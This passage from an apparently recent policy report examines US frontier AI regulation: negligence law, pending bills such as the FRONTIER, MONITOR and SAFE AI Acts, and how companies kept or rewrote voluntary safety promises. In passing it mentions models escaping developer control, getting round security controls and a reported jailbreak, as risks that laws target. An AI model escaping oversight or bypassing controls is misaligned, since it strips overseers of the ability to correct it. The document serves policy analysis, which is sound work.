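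A code can also influence what courts count as negligence. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and judges and juries often look at what others in the same business do. If six leading developers have promised outside audits, a victim can argue that a reasonable developer gets one, even if the defendant never signed the accord. But a company that follows common practice can still be held liable. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

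That case suggests an answer to Londoño's question in August about whether a company can still be liable if it makes a false safety claim and the government clears its model. Under ordinary negligence law it probably can, and the clearance would be evidence in its favour but not a complete defence. A legislature could change this by creating a safe harbour, which protects companies that follow an approved procedure, but BBB National Programs notes that the June order does not contain one. Companies would value this protection. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply.

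Lastly, a legislature can adopt a code as law. American engineers published a code for steam boilers in 1915 as a private standard, and many states later made it compulsory. California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies had voluntarily agreed in Seoul to write. The European Union lets companies use a code of practice to show that they comply with binding duties.

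The accord says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If Congress enacted the steps word for word, the law would require every developer to hire an auditor to confirm that its controls operated as the developer intended, but it would not require any developer to test a particular model or delay its release. Congress would have to add those requirements.

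## The case for binding law, and the bills before Congress

Unlike the accord, a statute could require every frontier company to submit to testing. It could also limit why, and for how long, officials may hold a model back. Members of Congress proposed several such laws in 2026. Their bills differ mainly in who does the testing and in whether a company may launch if officials do nothing.

### Cars, medicines and nuclear power

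On 20 August 2026, Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, published *Check Before Launch*, a short case for compulsory testing (Sexton, 2026). Sexton argues that the United States should check its most powerful AI models before they reach the public, as it does with cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Under the proposal, a model that failed the review could not go on sale. Sexton accepts that catastrophic harm from AI was still theoretical in August, but says that models already had abilities that could cause it, especially in hacking.

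Cars and nuclear reactors are regulated very differently in the United States. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no official approves a new car before dealers sell it. Regulators later test some cars and can order recalls. The operator of a nuclear reactor needs a licence, and reviewing a new design can take years. NuScale applied for certification of its small reactor at the end of 2016 and got it in January 2023. Comparing AI models to cars therefore supports binding standards and a power of recall, while comparing them to reactors supports requiring a licence.

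Drug approval is closest to what Sexton proposes. A drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually with trials in people, that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. The burden of proof is on the company because it knows more about the drug than anyone else and profits from selling early. AI developers likewise know the most about their models and profit from releasing them early. In one respect the argument is stronger for AI, because patients at least agree to take a risky drug, while a criminal could use a model to attack a hospital that never agreed to the risk.

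The comparison is weaker on timing. The FDA's target for an ordinary new drug is ten months from the date it accepts the application. A company that finished a major model every three months would have three newer ones waiting by the time the first was approved. Sexton concedes that the FDA can take years, citing a sunscreen ingredient it approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer can change a model every month.

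We also learn less from testing a model than from testing a drug. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. For a drug that 10,000 people will take, that means about ten serious reactions at most. If a model refuses 3,000 attempts at misuse, the same calculation allows up to 10,000 successes in ten million attempts, and people trying to misuse a model will keep changing their approach until something works.

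The FDA collects reports of rare reactions after it approves a drug, and Sexton wants AI evaluations to continue after release too. He also wants defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first, and decisions to block a model to be temporary and reversible where possible. These provisions would make his system more flexible than drug approval.

### Companies that walk away and officials who improvise

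Sexton also objects that a company can leave voluntary testing at any time. It has most reason to leave when it expects a bad result, which is also when the test matters most. The threat of legislation and fear of embarrassment may keep a well-known company in the scheme, but they will have less effect on a new one with no government customers and little reputation to lose.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, applied the same reasoning to evaluators who work inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and said only legislation could require them at every company. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators in, but no federal law makes Google, Meta or xAI do the same.

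Sexton's best argument, addressed to people who fear giving the government a veto over releases, is that it already has one. A statute could at least define when officials may use it. In June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, in Sexton's view, but drew a very different response. Five Democratic senators complained about such unpredictability in August, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

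But compulsory testing does not by itself produce equal treatment. Sexton admits that if the executive branch decides on releases, the White House may interfere in them too. An official with a general power to refuse "unsafe" models could favour a friendly company as easily as an official who controls exports could. Courts can overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, but a judgment that takes six months comes too late for a company facing a six-week delay. Published criteria and a fixed deadline would probably protect companies better than the right to sue.

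### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that he asked for:

- common protocols for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity and clear incident reporting
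- monitoring for misalignment
- prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls
- mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment

OpenAI also backed four California bills, two of which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the day before. The company calls its approach "reverse federalism," in which states create a common baseline and Congress later makes it national law.

The list includes detailed recommendations for what companies should do but little about who could stop them. A "gate" might mean approval from a federal official or a form that the company's own safety team signs.

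In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine companies periodically and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Companies could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the results.

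The draft would also override some state laws. In 2025 Amodei called a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation "too blunt", according to Biometric Update. He also asked Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk. The draft is consistent with his criticism of the ban if Anthropic's objection was to removing state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

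Amodei asked for more in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause but suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

That wait would slow research more than a review before release would, because a company can keep training its next model during a review. If a company makes a major advance every six months by using each model to build the next, a 60-day wait could lengthen the cycle to eight months. The delay would be shorter in practice, since staff could keep working with the older model.

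Both companies would gain from the laws they propose. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI was facing questions from state attorneys general about its testing incidents, and under a federal reporting rule it would know in advance what it had to disclose. After what happened to Fable 5, Anthropic would gain from a narrow blocking power, but only if the law also limited the government's use of export controls. A rule requiring evaluators would also burden Anthropic less than it would some rivals, because Anthropic already has METR's researchers on site.

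A rule may benefit its sponsor and still be a good rule. Amodei's waiting period is the hardest item to explain by self-interest, because it would first delay the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic.

### Private verifiers with a government licence

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted private organisations to do most of the checking of AI companies. They published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Both proposals would create independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that the government licenses and AI companies hire. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technology as the companies they check.

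The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires an applicant for a licence to tell the Commerce Department which tests and methods it would use, how it would keep them up to date and how it would get companies to fix problems. The applicant must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. Once licensed and hired, the IVO can see unredacted records and question staff. It reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot soften the report before officials read it.

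This improves on the White House accord, under which an auditor checks only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The FRONTIER Act provides for that kind of audit every year and also requires the IVO to judge whether the company's safety framework is good enough. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it does not write technical standards into law. Fathom, which supports independent verification, likes the idea of competing verifiers that the government can hold to a single public standard.

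The standard itself is less reassuring, because a company meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose, using invented figures, that a verifier values a model's benefits at $50 billion and thinks it has a 10% chance of causing $400 billion in damage. The expected damage is $40 billion, so on a literal reading the model passes. Most people would want a stricter rule for disasters. The Commerce Department could tighten the assessments through its regulations, but the bill does not require it to.

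A more familiar problem is that IVOs are paid by the companies they audit, which Sexton warns could turn them into rubber stamps. The bill's main safeguard is that the government must revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified turn out not to be adequately safe. The strength of that threat depends on how many clients the IVO has. Suppose it has four, all paying the same fee. It may lose one client if it refuses to approve a weak framework, but it loses all four if it approves the framework and the government later revokes its licence. An IVO that cared only about money would therefore approve the framework unless it thought the chance of losing its licence was above 25%. With two clients, the threshold is 50%.

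Only a handful of companies are large enough to need an IVO under the bill. If several verifiers compete for them, each will have one or two clients and little to lose from leniency, so competition may improve their methods while weakening their independence. Congress could avoid this by having the government assign a verifier to each company.

An IVO can also keep its licence by showing that it identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix, which the company ignored. This rule rewards honest warnings, but it also gives the IVO a reason to list every fault it can think of, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

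### What the bills would require

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes the July version of the FRONTIER Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025.

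| Bill | Who evaluates | What a company needs before release | Who can block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Hired auditors, plus IVOs for the largest companies | A published report on the model | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Overrides some |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVOs | No federal approval | The government | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Federal approval | The government | Keeps stronger ones |
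| SAFE AI Act draft | Government staff inside companies | Tests and compliance with federal standards | Commerce Secretary | Keeps stronger ones |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Energy Department | Participation in the department's testing programme | The release ban applies to companies that do not take part | No override |

**Models and companies covered.** The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the July FRONTIER Act both use computing power to define the models they cover, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. The FRONTIER Act then adds duties according to the company's size, measured over three years:

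| Size of company | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main extra duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by an IVO |

These limits would protect the startup in the earlier example that had raised only $50 million. But a company counts as large only if it exceeds both figures, so one that spent $8 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would not qualify. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish a report when it released the model.

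The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a model that took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026 would take only half the threshold by 2028. A company could then build an equally capable model without coming under the act.

**Incidents.** The July bill is stronger on accidents than California's law. A developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control over a frontier model, including one in internal use. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which California officials said did not meet their threshold. These incident reports would be confidential, and the public would see only anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2028. Developers could redact the reports they publish, but would have to send the government an unredacted copy. A federal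 regulator could therefore have read the evidence that Anthropic refused to show a British parliamentary committee.

**Penalties.** The July FRONTIER Act allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a new violation. A company that broke its reporting duties for 30 days could owe $30 million, much less than the $200 million gained by releasing early in the earlier two-company example. Defying an emergency order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk. Prison is likely to influence executives more than the fine. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day and no maximum.

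The SAFE draft relies partly on liability. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would help a victim like Hugging Face, but it may not cover cases where a model did what a criminal asked.

If the July FRONTIER Act became law on 1 January 2027, the main regulations would be due by the end of June, and companies would need their frameworks and first audits by January 2028. If the first IVO got its licence in October 2027, the largest companies would have until October 2028 to hire one. Most of the SAFE draft, if enacted on the same day, would apply 18 months later, from July 2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill gives the Energy Department only 90 days to set up its programme.

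More than one advance like the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview could happen during an 18-month wait. Even if Congress passed the strictest of these bills, the government would have to rely on voluntary testing in the meantime.

**State law.** In June, Obernolte and Trahan's draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should not pass the draft in that form, but that a similar bill with a narrower override and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill narrowed the override. Representative Scott Peters, one of its sponsors, still wanted uniform standards instead of a patchwork of 50 state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

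On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate to keep strong state laws. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government instead of companies. All three December bills meet the request on state law, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The SAFE draft also provides for federal safety standards, but the revised FRONTIER Act does not.

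The SAFE draft is the only one of the three that directly addresses how fast companies develop AI. It would let CAISI limit the growth of a model's capabilities, or the resources that go into building it, and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that the agency could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This power goes well beyond Amodei's waiting period and depends even more on the judgment of a small agency.

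Smaller bills address some of the same issues. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to the July letter from AI company employees.

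### One model under each set of rules

Suppose a very large company finishes a model in April that can complete 120 of 200 expert hacking exercises. It wants to give the model to trusted partners on 1 May and to the public on 1 June. (The company is invented, and each bill is treated as fully in force.)

**The present arrangements.** In March the company may ask the government whether the June executive order covers the model. If the director of the NSA decides that it does, the company may hand the model over for up to 30 days before 1 May. CAISI may test it too. If the testers find on 28 April that the model can break into hospital networks, they can ask the company to wait, but under these agreements only the company can delay the launch. To stop it, officials would have to use a power in some other law, as they did with Fable 5.

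Under the July FRONTIER Act, the company can launch on 1 May if it publishes its report by then. An IVO that last reported in March can wait until September to report again. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend or restrict the model, even during development. The Secretary is therefore the only person outside the company who can delay the launch. Sexton's main criticism is that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it.

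A dispute over definitions is also likely. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". If a rival already sells a model with the same hacking ability, a company could argue that its own model adds nothing new.

Under the **revised FRONTIER Act**, too, the company needs no approval to launch, and the government can block the model if it considers it dangerous. The main difference is that states could still enforce stronger rules, so a state official might also delay the launch.

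Under the **MONITOR Act**, the company cannot release the model until the government approves it. A slow IVO or an official who fails to act can therefore delay the launch, even if nobody has found anything wrong. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

A deadline would limit that kind of delay, but developers might then release models before testing is complete. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed framework that would require CAISI to test models before release but let developers ship if the agency ran out of time. The strength of such a rule depends on the agency's capacity to finish. Congress could give officials 30 days and allow one extension if they publish their reasons for it.

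Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators are already inside the company in April and test the model before the company's own staff can deploy it. Their work and the federal standards can each delay the model at that stage, months before the public launch, and the Commerce Secretary can block release if the model seems unacceptably dangerous. This is the earliest check in any of the bills. It could catch a dangerous model before employees connect it to other systems, though the evaluators would need safe test environments of their own.

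The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require a frontier AI company to take part in the Energy Department's programme and give officials the code, training data or model weights they ask for. The company could not release its model until it complied. The department could therefore delay the release by asking for more material, but the bill does not set a test score that the model has to reach.

The choice between these bills depends largely on which mistake seems worse. If officials are slow or inattentive, a dangerous model can be released under either version of the FRONTIER Act, while the MONITOR Act can keep a harmless model off the market and deny people any help it would have given them in defending their networks. A sensible compromise might require approval only for models that score above a published threshold on hacking or biological tests, and let the rest launch unless officials object.

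### The bills' status in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by early December. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, includes only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent.

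| Bill | Status |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (H.R. 9925) | Introduced and sent to House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed by Trahan, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Announced by Schiff on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced in September 2025, not enacted |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with sponsors from both parties. Industry had objected to the June draft's audits and data-sharing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In December, Trahan was still talking to Obernolte about the revised version.

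The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a full draft soon afterwards. In his announcement of the MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff described the bill as part of a larger package on AI safety.

The Senate had seemed closer to acting in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on the 10th that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according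 to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Leaders control most of the Senate's time. A bill can skip the usual steps by unanimous consent, but a single senator can prevent that by objecting.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then must start again. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, which should help bills with mostly Democratic sponsors get hearings and votes. To become law, a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Trump's June order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, so he could sign the revised FRONTIER Act more easily than the MONITOR Act.

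## Whether companies keep voluntary promises

Until Congress passes one of these bills, what happens before a frontier model's release depends mostly on the company's promises and whether it keeps them. AI companies have made safety promises to governments since 2023, so there is now a record to examine.

### What companies promised the White House in 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet for the meeting, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), promised that the administration would also pursue bipartisan legislation. Eight more companies signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. All of them made essentially the same eight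 commitments:

1. Have staff and outsiders red-team new models, looking for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking.
2. Work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the parameters that anyone who stole them could use to run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images.
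6. Publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations.
7. Carry out research on AI's risks to society.
8. Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies intended these commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Congress has passed no such regulations. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments, so by their own terms they still apply in the United States. However, the text doesn't specify whose regulations would end them, so a company could argue that California's or the European Union's already have.

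The companies' promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the industry's best at the time. In September 2023 the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under either version, a company could release a cheaper or slightly weaker model without testing it or publishing a report.

### How sixteen companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first comprehensive check. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on each indicator.

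A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers searched blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and other documents published by the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to find ones they had missed. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

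The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, the last to sign, scored 13.3%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Their average was either 17% or 23%, because the paper gives Palantir no points in one place and full marks in another. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of them made no models that produce either and mostly got these points automatically. Without the four labelling indicators, the overall average falls to about 47%.

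The indicators that matter most for model release varied widely:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Have outsiders red-team it | 8 |
| Have the company's own staff red-team it | 7 |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-team for every listed kind of risk | 2 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |

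Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the points for sharing information with government through their 2024 testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Those agreements were also voluntary, and the companies' earlier promise to share information helped bring them about.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. The type of company probably explains more of this gap than any greater commitment among those that signed early. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, and they averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average for the later group. Some of the later companies hardly built models of their own, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them.

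### What public documents can show

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, since only the sixth commitment required companies to publish reports on their models. For example, a company might have an excellent programme for catching disloyal employees and sensibly keep the details private.

A point can also be misleading. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A document that describes red-teaming doesn't prove that the testing was done well, or that the company did it because of the commitments.

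The scores depend heavily on judgment. The two researchers initially agreed on 75.6% of items, compared with the roughly 50% expected if each had awarded points by coin flip.

In one case the scoring was stricter than the promise. The fourth commitment lets a company either set up rewards for reporting flaws or add its AI systems to an existing reward scheme. The researchers scored the two options as separate indicators, so a company that did only one got half marks. The average score was 34%. If either option counts as keeping the promise, eight of the 16 companies kept it, including all seven original signatories.

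The study found that the public could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, although most had more than 15 months to act and the promises were partly meant to earn public trust. This finding is limited, but it is awkward for defenders of voluntary commitments.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* had already reported shortcomings. Several people told Transformer that the commitments were still a good first step, because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of rules. That is a fair defence of promises made in 2023, when there were few existing rules to copy, but it becomes weaker each year that Congress doesn't turn a prototype into law.

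### The Seoul frameworks

The promise that 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 was easier to check, because it had a deadline. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. In the most extreme cases, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

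Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (November 2025) still counts eight companies that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

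A compliance rate of 60% is poor for a promise to publish a document. But the 12 companies that published frameworks include all the leading American developers, so the missing frameworks are a smaller problem than the low rate makes them seem. The missing frameworks that matter most are those of the Chinese companies, which release open-weight models that cannot be withdrawn after release.

A company may publish a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These criteria are much stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke its promise. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice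 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Many of the missing commitments must therefore be feasible, since another company has already made them.

The companies agreed in Seoul that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but their frameworks fall short of that promise. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable", and most use phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development.

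Outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends independent reviews, which Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission. Anthropic limited its reviews to checking whether it had followed its procedures, so they didn't cover whether those procedures reduced the risk.

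By July 2026, the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, partly because legal deadlines were approaching. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### Companies that rewrote their promises

A company can also keep its promises by changing them. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of the frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind:

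| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside red teams would test its safeguards | No commitment to outside testing of safeguards |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | A threshold for "substantially accelerating" research, with no figure |
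| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" oversees them |

Some of these changes may have been reasonable. The xAI document from February was a draft, and either company may have stricter unpublished procedures. But at Seoul the companies had agreed to publish their reasons when they changed their approach, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. If they are right, xAI and Google DeepMind did not keep that commitment.

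Google DeepMind's new version also lets it justify releasing a model by arguing that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Anthropic had a similar clause.

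Such clauses spare a company from holding back alone, but they let small increases in risk add up. If, as a hypothetical, each new model is 5% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, then after ten releases the riskiest model is about 63% riskier than at the start, even though no company raised the risk by more than 5%.

The most important change was to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't put the necessary safety measures in place, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, announced on 24 February 2026, removed that promise (Anthropic, 2026).

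Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, defends the change. It points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Given that warning, Anthropic did not deceive anyone who read the whole document. The warning also means that Anthropic never promised to pause regardless of what competitors did, though many people thought it had.

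Anthropic explained its reasons at length, as the Seoul commitments require, and added some new duties. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Such reviews can be useful. In the autumn, METR publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's August risk report, which nobody could have done if the policy had been unwritten.

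Even so, the change strongly supports the argument that a company will withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes too burdensome. Anthropic's complaint about regulation also suggests that some companies would find it easier to keep such a promise if a law bound their rivals too.

Anthropic has continued to revise the policy often. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and five more since February 2026. These frequent changes make it hard for outsiders to know which promise applied to which model.

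### Late reports and costly precautions

Companies have sometimes kept promises too late for them to be useful. At Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. By the following April, three had still not given the government's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

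In March 2025 Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in a release it called "experimental". It published the model card about three weeks later. A safety report is much less useful to customers and outside researchers after millions of people have started using the model. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. That was arguably consistent with the White House commitments, which cover only models more powerful than the company's best existing model.

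OpenAI did better with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that the company could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in its own framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI had never given a model this rating, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. The company released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, describes the added protections.

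OpenAI said publicly that its new model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, when it could have found a reason to rate the model one level lower and avoid the expense. This is good evidence that a written framework can influence a company when money is at stake. However, only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, and OpenAI's leadership made the final decision on whether the safeguards were good enough.

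When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it took the expensive precaution of applying a stricter level of protection. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for that level, but it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. Eight days earlier, though, Anthropic had made the level easier to meet by revising its policy to narrow the kinds of insider that the security had to withstand.

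In both cases the company promised extra safeguards and then added them. That is expensive, but the company can still sell the model. A company gives up much more by keeping a promise to stop, and there is no public case of a leading developer halting the training of a frontier model because its own policy required it. This may be partly because the companies' safeguards were always ready in time, but outsiders can't tell because the companies themselves decide whether the safeguards are ready.

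### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

AI companies have made safety promises for only a few years, so older industries offer better evidence on what happens to such promises over a decade. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In polls, Americans blamed the chemical industry as a whole, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

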